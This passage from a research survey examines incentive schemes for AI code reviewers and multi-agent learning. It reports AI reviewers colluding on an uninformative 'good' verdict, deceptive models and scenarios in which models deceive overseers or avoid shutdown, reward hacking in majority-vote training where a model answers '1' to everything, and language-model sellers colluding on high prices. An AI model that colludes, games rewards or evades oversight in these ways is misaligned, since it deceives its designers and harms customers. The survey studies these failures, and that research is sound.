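In a third task, models predicted where a missing hiker would be found. Prompts about landmarks and likely routes helped only when the hiker had been near a salient feature.

### Similar coordination, different cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models had fairly similar coordination rates, from 62% to 85%, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did.

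This is only indirect evidence about focal points. Affonso replaced the option names with random letters and shuffled their order, which removes many of the cues that make an option stand out. Models also saw the full history of play, so they could coordinate by repeating whatever had worked. The coordination average includes two stag hunts and a focal-point game, but also matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching.

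The differences in cooperation do not directly predict honesty either. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means helping the other player. In the reviewers' game, both reviewers earn the most by always giving the same answer, so a model inclined to help its partner might be more willing to collude against the designer.

### When a default beats the truth

Two reviewers who ignore the code and try to guess each other's standard answer earn more than two honest ones if they match more than 68% of the time. The Nottingham questions give a rough idea of when this might happen. On the question about prizes, two people trying to coordinate would match 87% of the time, because money was an obvious choice, while two models would match only 54% of the time. On the question about times of the week, the prompt about Nottingham raised the models' chance of matching to 95%. Reviewers can therefore earn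 more by coordinating on an obvious default than by being honest, but they may not if the default is less obvious.

AI code reviewers could plausibly default to approving every change or writing that they found no problems. A designer can weaken defaults based on position by showing each reviewer the possible verdicts in a different random order, but reviewers could still converge on the word "good". Using models from different families may also reduce accidental agreement, while still letting accurate reviewers agree about the code.

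Instructions might also make honesty more salient, as Kong and colleagues suggest for human surveys. Prompts affected the Nottingham answers, which makes this plausible for language models, although those questions had no true answer to report. But an instruction does not change the payments, so they would begin to reinforce honesty only if the share of reviewers following the instruction exceeded the break-even share.

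## How does a pretrained starting point change the outcome?

Before training under an incentive scheme begins, a language model has learned to predict very large amounts of text and has usually been fine-tuned, so it already behaves in a particular way. This behaviour is its *starting policy*. In the reviewers' game, it determines whether the reviewers start above or below the 73.5% break-even share.

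The starting policy also limits which strategies training can reinforce, because reinforcement learning rewards only the outputs a model produces. If a reviewer uses a strategy once in 10,000 reviews and each training step samples 512 reviews, the strategy appears about once every 20 steps. This can help the designer. Correlated agreement rewards reversed verdicts as highly as honest ones, but a pretrained model already uses "good" and "bad" in their ordinary senses and would rarely try reversing them. However, a model that habitually approves everything will also rarely try honest reviewing.

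### The KL penalty in the reviewers' game

Developers often strengthen the starting policy's influence with a KL penalty. Training then maximises the average reward minus *b* times the KL divergence of the model from its starting policy, where *b* is the weight of the penalty. To compute the divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's current probability to its starting probability, and average this over the outputs the model now gives.

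In the well-known solution for fixed rewards, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(reward/*b*), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An output with a starting probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however high its reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution to analyse self-training.

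Suppose two copies of a reviewer each choose between honesty and always saying "good", and start out honest with probability *x*₀. Honesty's advantage in pay is again 0.68*x* − 0.5, where *x* is the current probability of honesty. Training settles where

*x*/(1 − *x*) = *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀) × exp((0.68*x* − 0.5)/*b*).

In words, the odds of honesty end up at the starting odds times a factor that depends on how honest the partner has become.

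| Honesty at the start | End with no penalty | End with *b* = 0.1 | End with *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| 75% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 60% | 0% | 1% | 57% |
| 5% | 0% | Below 0.1% | 3% |

With or without the penalty, honesty rises only if it starts above 73.5%. The penalty is zero until the model changes, so the first training step depends only on the rewards. After that, the penalty limits how far the reviewers move from their starting point. If honesty starts at 60%, a light penalty barely slows its decline, while a heavy one almost stops it.

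A heavy penalty preserves a bad starting policy just as well as a good one. Under correlated agreement with no penalty and no effort cost, training leads to full honesty from any starting share of honesty above zero. With a penalty of *b* = 0.1, reviewers that start 5% honest end up only 5.5% honest. With *b* = 0.01, they would become almost completely honest, but a penalty that light would do little to protect a good starting policy under the simple agreement payment.

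The protection also disappears if the developer keeps resetting the reference point to the current model. With *b* = 1 and a 60% start, honesty falls to 57% before the first reset, then to 54%, 50% and 45%, and eventually towards zero.

### Pretraining text about AI

Pretraining text about AI can shift a model's starting policy. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the text about AI systems. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

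The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios and told them to respond as an AI assistant. Each scenario offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving overseers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered only some of the scenarios.

| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
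| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and some of the benefit survived fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the fine-tuned model whose base training included extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Developers may not need to retrain from the beginning, since adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training gave most of the benefit.

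But fine-tuning can change how the models rank. After fine-tuning, the model that had read extra bad examples behaved better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

A shift of this size could change the outcome of the reviewers' game. Models that choose the misaligned action 45% and 9% of the time make the acceptable choice 55% and 91% of the time, and the break-even share lies between those last two figures. But the scenarios were two-option questions with no rewards, and the fine-tuning did not include reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, so it is unclear whether good habits from pretraining would last if a scheme rewarded the model for dropping them.

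### Retraining a deceptive model

Sometimes the starting model is already dishonest. Qiu, Carroll and Allen tried to retrain such a model with peer prediction in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Their rule uses a separate language model, the expert, to measure how informative each answer is. The expert first calculates how probable one participant's answer is given only the question. It then recalculates the probability after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

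log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

The scheme adds up these scores over all pairs of participants and all experts. It can handle long answers, and those in the experiments typically included 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning. The idea is that a participant who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while one who gets it wrong is less able to predict a correct answer.

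Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove that honest answers and accurate expert predictions form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. This theorem assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Their second theorem allows different beliefs. In that case, if there are enough participants and experts from the same population, nobody can gain more than a small amount by being dishonest while everyone else is honest.

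In the reviewers' game, two honest reviewers would average about 0.07 each under this rule, using natural logarithms. Two who always say "good" would earn nothing if the expert has noticed the pattern, because the expert would then expect each "good" and learn nothing from it. But an expert who still expects honest reports would think that one "good" raises the probability of another from 50% to 68%, so the two reviewers who always say "good" would earn 0.31 each.

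A fixed expert can therefore make the uninformative equilibrium the highest-reward one again. The theorem avoids this by assuming that experts are also rewarded for accurate predictions, but the researchers did not use those rewards in their experiments.

For the training test, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. They first fine-tuned the model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To produce better training data, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions, with one copy instructed to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers.

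The researchers then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the training never used the correct answers. Peer prediction also worked better than asking the small expert or a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

This is good evidence that training on the scores can correct a bad starting policy when most of the comparison answers are honest. Three of the four participants were honest, and the deceptive model learned from their answers. A group of deceptive models that learned only from each other would have a much worse starting point.

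Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested this concern by scoring groups of four with one, two or three deceptive members. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. Honest and deceptive participants would therefore score equally at some honest share between 50% and 75%.

An expert with 360 million parameters was harder to fool. Honest participants still scored higher when two of the four participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also changed one participant's answer from honest to deceptive while keeping the others fixed. With the smaller expert, this lowered that participant's score on the whole, even when most of the others were deceptive. This suggests that a lone participant could gain by leaving a deceptive group.

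One possible explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the participant's help and a misleading answer does more damage. In a separate test, the correlation between the expert's scores and whether answers were correct was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion, so using a stronger expert could make the scheme worse.

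The correlation between average scores and accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics but −0.56 for general knowledge. The theorems cover participants who deceive alone, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen regard protection against collusion as an open problem.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In majority-vote training, a model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. This is close to a reviewers' game between many copies of one model.

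With a large number of honest reviewers whose errors are independent, the majority verdict is almost always right. An honest reviewer matches it 80% of the time, and one who always says "good" matches it half the time. The majority stays right as long as more than 62.5% of the reviewers are honest. Below that, the majority calls bad code good, so always saying "good" earns 1 and honesty earns 0.5. Voting lowers the break-even share from 73.5% to 62.5%, but a constant answer still earns more than honesty once everyone gives it.

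Experiments with real models have followed a similar pattern. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 answers per question. Its accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. On two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

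Accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model was writing incoherent text and giving 1 as the final answer to every problem. This was the best possible strategy for earning the reward.

The run's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. At that weight, under the formula above, a reward advantage of 1 could multiply the odds of a behaviour by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty was far too weak to prevent the collapse. The KL divergence rose sharply as accuracy fell.

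A similar collapse can happen even when the model still reasons correctly. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that worked through a problem correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer because that answer earned agreement. The paper's method reduces this problem by rewarding agreement across differently worded versions of a question, but in principle a model that answers 0 to everything would still earn the reward.

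He et al. explain that, in majority-vote training on a single question, the probability of the most common answer approaches 1 if that answer stays the most common and each update makes it more likely. This happens whether or not the answer is correct. Their calculation measures each update from the current model, so no fixed starting policy holds the model back. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward for confidence. Training changed whether the model's main answer was correct on only three problems. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

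#### Why does accuracy improve at first?

Making a model more confident in its existing answers can't explain all the early gains, because the models also improve on problems outside the training set. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines the updates from many questions. If the wrong majority answers have little in common, their updates point in different directions and largely cancel out, while the updates from correct answers reinforce each other.

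In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other questions in the batch influenced the update much more than each question's own wrong label did.

Wilson and colleagues tested the explanation by corrupting correct labels in two ways. They measured how closely the expected update matched the update from correct labels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Flipping 20% of labels at random left the similarity at about 1. Flipping 20% based on response length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way made the update point slightly away from the correct direction. Occasional unrelated mistakes are therefore much less dangerous than a shared habit, such as giving the same answer to everything.

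Training on correct answers still worked better. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 percentage points, compared with 26 for training on correct answers. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by only 3 points with majority-vote training and 10 with correct answers. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give in a single try the answer it would already have reached by voting. The runs were short and had no KL penalty, so they provide little evidence about the later collapse.

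#### What prevents the collapse?

The starting model makes a large difference. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority-vote training stayed stable only for a model that had already specialised in mathematics, and all the others failed during long runs. He and colleagues found that an ordinary Qwen model's rewards were almost entirely inaccurate by step 200, while a related model with earlier reasoning training kept its reward accuracy above 80%. They suggest using time until collapse to choose a starting model, because models that lasted longer also gained more from training on correct answers.

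They also tried different KL penalties, sampling temperatures, batch sizes and numbers of answers per question. Nearly all settings eventually failed, and even a combination of the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The amount of training data mattered more. In runs of 600 steps, training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse.

When trained on 32 problems, the model improved on other tests even when almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. Training on small sets seems to change the model's answers to particular problems without giving it a habit of answering everything the same way.

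Shafayat and colleagues found three other ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- Stopping early works if the developer has a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of the training problems was enough to find a point close to the peak.
- Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for at least three passes through the data. The model's own level of agreement was enough to identify these problems.
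- Taking the majority answers from the original model once, and then keeping them fixed, made training stable with similar accuracy.

The last method, fixing the target answers, removes the "always 1" equilibrium because copies can no longer earn more by all switching to a new answer together. But any mistakes in the original model's majority answers remain. The model may also learn less from these answers as it changes. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but produced much less of the improvement that correct labels would have.

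### When different models make the same mistakes

Using several different models may help less with this problem than it seems, because models that learned from similar text may share mistakes as well as knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate overall or had characteristics in common. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

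Voting can't correct such mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in models that judge which of two responses is better. The errors of their ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21. This makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, using the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation.

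More capable judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Similar training data is a plausible cause of correlated errors between models, but these experiments do not establish it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by 15 models. Errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models on robust measures, and models from the same family were no more alike than others. Features of the questions could also explain the correlation, but mistakes in the answer key were not its main cause. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for how difficult the items were for weaker judges did not remove the correlation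 between frontier judges.

In the reviewers' game, shared errors make honesty more stable but less useful. Suppose each reviewer is still right 80% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| **How often honest reviewers agree** | 68% | 86% |
| **Break-even share of honest reviewers** | 73.5% | 58% |
| **Chance that the verdict is right when they agree** | 94% | 85% |
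| **Average pay under correlated agreement** | 0.18 | 0.36 |

When reviewers start from a pretrained model, honest ones agree more often, so the scheme rewards them more and honesty remains the better strategy even with more dishonest partners. But their agreement is less reliable evidence that the verdict is right. Correlated agreement scoring, which rewards agreement beyond chance, doesn't fix this because it also rewards reviewers who misread an item in the same way.

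The designer can't detect this from two reviewers' reports alone, because two reviewers who were each right 92% of the time, with independent errors, would produce the same pattern of agreement. Their shared verdicts would be right 99% of the time instead of 85%.

Agreement between models can still be informative when they share some errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports in its title that consensus can outperform models trained to check reasoning steps, and its panel of models was unanimous but wrong on only 2% to 3% of 198 science questions. The genuine mistakes came from shared conventions or assumptions, such as the usual way of reporting a chemical quantity. A model trained on the panel's agreement would learn these mistakes as if they were correct.

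Choosing judges from different companies may not help much, since Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges shared about as many errors across companies as within one. Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. Adding five small open models to six frontier models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But greater independence did not guarantee better verdicts. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure shared errors and choose a voting method.

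## When do separately trained agents settle on collusion?

Copies of one model may give the same answers because they share a starting policy. But agents that different companies train separately, with no way to communicate, can also reach a collusive equilibrium. Most of the evidence comes from pricing, where several firms each let an algorithm set the price of a product. If all the prices stay high, the firms earn more at their customers' expense.

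Sellers face different incentives from those in the reviewers' game. A reviewer loses reward by being honest while its partner always says "good", so that equilibrium needs no enforcement. But a seller whose rival charges a high price gains by charging a little less, so high prices can last only if something makes undercutting unprofitable. The threat of retaliation can do that when the same sellers compete repeatedly.

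### How threats create more equilibria

Most of the experiments below use versions of one simulated market. In the two-firm version, the firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make, and customers can also choose not to buy.

| Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 |

If the firms set prices only once, the only equilibrium is for both to charge 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92, but two separate firms would each want to undercut that price.

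Now suppose the firms compete every day. Each charges 1.92 until somebody charges less, after which both charge 1.47 from then on. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 gains about 7 on the first day and loses about 11 on every later day. Staying at 1.92 is better if the firm values tomorrow's profit at more than about 39% of today's, so the monopoly price is now also an equilibrium for patient firms. The same threat can sustain any price between 1.47 and 1.92, and charging 1.47 every day is still an equilibrium.

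Repetition can also create problems for peer prediction. Under the Jurca–Faltings rule for four reviewers, three can say "good" and earn 1 each while the fourth says "bad" and earns 0.1. This is an equilibrium even in a single round, though a poor one for the dissenter. Reviewers who meet repeatedly can take turns dissenting and average 0.775 each, compared with 0.33 for reporting honestly.

### Algorithms that learned to punish

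Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether algorithms would find such threats by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table of how much it expects to earn in the long run from each of 15 prices, in each of 225 situations. A situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. After each period, the algorithm updates one entry in the table:

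new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate in the next situation).

Here *α* is the learning rate and *δ* is the weight on the future. The algorithm chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimated value. It starts with no information about demand or its rival, and nobody tells it to collude.

The researchers measured profit gain on a scale where 0% is the competitive level of profit and 100% is the monopoly level. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. The average was 85% in the setting they studied most closely. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, which seems to be a slower decline than in experiments with people. Even when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's,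 the gain was 71%.

To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the original cut. In more than 95% of cases, the price war made the forced cut unprofitable.

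None of the algorithms learned to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that permanent punishment would not survive training, because a random experiment would eventually trigger it and keep both firms stuck at low prices.

With mid-range settings, the algorithms' strategies took 850,000 periods on average to stop changing. A firm that let such an algorithm learn in a real market could lose money for a long time before its strategy settled.

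### Collusion or incomplete learning?

High prices can also result from algorithms that haven't learned to compete. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. The firms restricted output, which raises prices, but they did so even more when they had no memory of past actions. A firm without memory cannot punish anyone, so those high prices could not have been a collusive equilibrium.

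Calvano and colleagues used three checks to tell the two apart:

- **Is each strategy a best response?** They held one algorithm's final strategy fixed and calculated the most its rival could have earned against it. In about half the sessions, both algorithms were already playing a best response. The average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%.
- **Does undercutting pay?** The forced price cuts showed that it usually didn't.
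- **Do high prices disappear when collusion is impossible?** Algorithms with no memory earned little more than competitive profits. When the weight on the future fell to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from rounding prices to the available options.

Together, these checks are good evidence of collusion in this market, but the first covers only situations that arise in normal play. The algorithms very rarely played a best response in every possible situation, although their average loss across all situations was still under 2%.

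The amount of exploration also matters. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a dispute in which several researchers attribute apparently collusive prices to insufficient exploration. Calvano and colleagues' own results partly support this explanation, since many of their sessions with little exploration did not end in equilibrium.

The learning rule can also change the outcome. Lee reports that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that whether prices end up competitive depends on the algorithm also learning from counterfactual payoffs, meaning what it would have earned at other prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that, in the same work by Asker and colleagues, merely telling Q-learning algorithms that lower prices increase sales had a substantial effect.

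A plausible reason is that a standard Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged. If it tried 1.66 only when its rival was also charging a low price, it may underestimate what 1.66 can earn and stop trying it. An algorithm that learns from counterfactual payoffs would find, whenever its rival charged 1.92, that 1.66 would have earned 41 instead of 34. That comparison leaves out any price war that would have followed, so it makes undercutting look better than it is. Language models in reinforcement learning are more like the standard Q-learner, in that they learn from the actions they took rather than from counterfactual payoffs.

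### What happens with a new partner

Algorithms that collude with one partner may fail to collude with another. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms in a similar market and got average profit gains of 70% to 87%. They then matched each algorithm with one from a different session, keeping the market and the learned strategies the same. Average profits fell to the competitive level and stayed there, however long the new pairs played.

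The algorithms had *overfitted*, meaning their strategies depended on details of the partner they had trained with. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but punish price cuts in very different ways. When an algorithm from one pair was paired with an algorithm from the other, they often failed to return to the high price.

Collusion largely recovered when the algorithms kept learning, but this again took a very long time. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average.

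Eschenbaum and colleagues found that prices stayed high when algorithms faced a new partner, at least in markets with higher costs, if each algorithm could see only its own previous price. They call this robust collusion, but it would fail the checks above. Once its strategy is fixed, an algorithm that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so the rival could undercut it freely. These high prices look more like incomplete learning than collusion.

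The results suggest that mixing agents from separate training runs could disrupt collusion, at least until the agents learn to work with each other. They also suggest that testing agents only with unfamiliar partners could miss agents that would collude again if they met their original partners.

### Exploring less when profits are high

These experiments show that learning can reach collusion, but not why it should favour collusion over the competitive equilibrium. Wang and Wu prove that one family of learning rules does favour it. Each agent holds a belief about how the others will act in every situation. Learning then repeats four steps:

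1. The agents play many rounds without changing their strategies. Each plays close to a best response to its belief, with a little randomness.
2. At the end of this period, each agent may run a statistical test of whether the others' behaviour fits its belief.
3. If the belief fails the test, the agent draws a new one at random. If it passes, the agent usually keeps it but occasionally explores by drawing a new one anyway.
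4. Each agent switches to a near-best response to its current belief.

The probability of exploring after a passed test is *ξ* raised to the power *f*(*V*), where *ξ* is between 0 and 1, *V* is the long-run payoff the agent expects, and *f* is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Agents that expect a higher payoff therefore explore less.

Suppose *ξ* is 0.01 and *f*(*V*) is *V*. In one equilibrium, two agents earn 3 and 1, and in another, they earn 1.5 each. The agent that earns 1 explores after 1% of its tests, while agents that earn 1.5 each explore after 0.1% of theirs. The second equilibrium therefore lasts about five times as long, even though its total payoff is lower. As *ξ* shrinks, the ratio between the two durations grows without limit.

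Wang and Wu assume that a single explorer can always adopt a strategy that makes everyone's beliefs fail the test. All the agents may then draw new beliefs, and any equilibrium can come next. The long-run time spent in an equilibrium therefore depends on how long it lasts each time the agents reach it, which depends on the agent most likely to explore. The stochastically stable outcomes are the approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest *f*(*V*) among the agents. In the reviewers' game, this rule would select a constant answer over honesty.

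#### Why the rule selects collusion

Wang and Wu apply the theorem to repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. In the competitive equilibrium, each of two firms produces 4 units and earns 16. If each produces 3 instead, each earns 18, but either could then earn 20 by producing 4.

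A temporary threat is enough to prevent this. Both firms produce 3, and if either departs from the plan, both produce 4 for the next two periods. A firm that overproduces gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in each of the two punishment periods, so if the firms are patient enough, following this plan is an equilibrium in which each earns 18. Since the learning rule selects equilibria with the highest possible minimum payoff, it cannot select one that pays only 16.

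The general theorem covers any number of firms. It requires that the firms be patient, remember enough past periods, and observe each other's output accurately enough, and that some combination of outputs give every firm more than the competitive equilibrium does. Under these conditions, the learning rule can be set so that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. If the firms are identical, their profits can come as close as desired to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount, which is often the monopoly level. Longer memory never lowers the minimum payoff the firms expect in the selected equilibrium, because they can ignore the extra information.

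"Collusive" here means that the firm with the lowest profit earns more than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. When firms differ, a stronger firm could still earn less in a collusive outcome than it would under competition.

Several assumptions carry the result:

- **Exploration depends on payoff.** This is what does the selecting. The algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' experiment explored on a fixed schedule, whatever they earned, so the theorem does not explain why they colluded.
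- **Firms share the same function *f*.** Otherwise, the outcome can favour whichever firm explores more readily.
- **Agents know a lot about the game.** They must be able to calculate a near-best response to any belief, and their observations must let them tell the others' possible strategies apart.
- **Tests are almost always right.** Errors must be much rarer than exploration. This requires long periods in which nobody changes strategy, and all the firms must coordinate these periods and restart the game many times.
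- **Exploration is extremely rare.** The theorem describes the limit as *ξ* approaches zero, so it has the same problem of long waits as other predictions based on rare errors.

Wang and Wu acknowledge that the method's practical use is limited because it needs coordination and the number of situations grows rapidly. Collusion is inevitable for this kind of learner under these conditions, but this doesn't show that pricing algorithms in general will collude.

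### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn how markets work. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each copy received up to 100 periods of history and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or price wars.

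The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the model should avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to close to monopoly profits and significantly higher prices than the second, which had an average price of 1.69. When asked, models given the first prompt also answered that undercutting increases sales, so missing information does not explain the difference.

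Wording had a similar effect in auctions. Bidders reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for those reminded that higher bids win more often.

An instruction intended to encourage competition can also fail. In theory, a firm that cares less about the future should be more willing to undercut its rivals. The researchers added a statement to the second prompt that earlier profits are preferable to later ones, but prices hardly changed. Price wars came up 1.7 times as often in the models' plans, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

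Fish and colleagues also tested whether writing about price wars in the model's notes affected the prices it set. They returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the model set prices again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

The models retaliated only mildly, however. With the first prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the model's next price was on average only 0.01 lower. If that pattern held for large cuts, a firm that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would earn about 39 per period instead of 34, because its rival's price would eventually fall by only about 0.05. The models may respond more harshly to a large, sudden cut than this average suggests, but the high prices may be due more to the models' caution than to an effective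 threat of retaliation.

The behaviour has persisted in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt and a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79, and the profit gain was 43% on Calvano and colleagues' scale.

#### Markets with several models

Firms may buy pricing tools from different companies, so Lee tested markets in which four sellers used 11 combinations of four models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. Lee chose each provider's cheapest model and kept reasoning to a minimum.

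| Model used by all four sellers | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 Nano | None |

GPT-5 Nano's result shows that prices can be high without collusion. Its prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so customers paid more but the sellers gained nothing. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling.

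Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. On average, mixed markets did not differ significantly from single-model markets, and only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model results would suggest, because Gemini started with the highest price and the others could follow. Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that undercut it slightly. Settled markets responded to a new price cut only about one time in five.

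Language models have found other ways to collude. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms competed in markets for two products. Lee reports that each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, which left each with a market of its own. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the same kind of market to test remedies. According to Lee, telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement system did.

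### When a person sets prices by hand

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyzes a mathematical model of a market with both people and AI agents. Prices range from 0 to 1, production is free, and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. The AI agents begin in an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can have any price in that range. A person then replaces one of the agents and uses a no-regret strategy, which earns about as much as the best fixed price would have.

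Suppose ten agents charge 1 and share the customers equally, so each earns 0.1 per round. They threaten to charge 0.1 forever if anyone undercuts them. An agent that undercuts profits once and can then earn at most 0.1 per round, so it gains almost nothing over a long game. A person who experiments with lower prices triggers the threat, learns to charge just under 0.1, and wins every customer. The market price falls from 1 to about 0.1.

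A better-designed threat can keep the price higher, but there is a limit. Because the agents began in an equilibrium, the person cannot earn more than about 0.1 by leaving it. If the other sellers' prices were all above 0.5 at the same time in more than 20% of cases, the person would have earned more than that by always charging 0.5. Applying the same reasoning to every possible price shows that the average market price is at most (1 + ln *N*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of sellers. This limit is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.056 with 100.

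If the sellers earn different amounts, a similar limit applies as long as the person replaces an agent whose profit is at or below the median. If the person replaces the most profitable agent, the price can stay close to 1. When *M* people set prices this way, the price is at most about *M*/*e*^(*M* − 1) whatever the remaining agents do, which is about 0.41 with three people and 0.09 with five.

The result for a single person assumes that the agents don't adapt. If they know who has stopped colluding and can form a new equilibrium around that person, they no longer need to carry out the old threat, and the price can stay near 1 in a market of any size. More capable AI agents might well do this.

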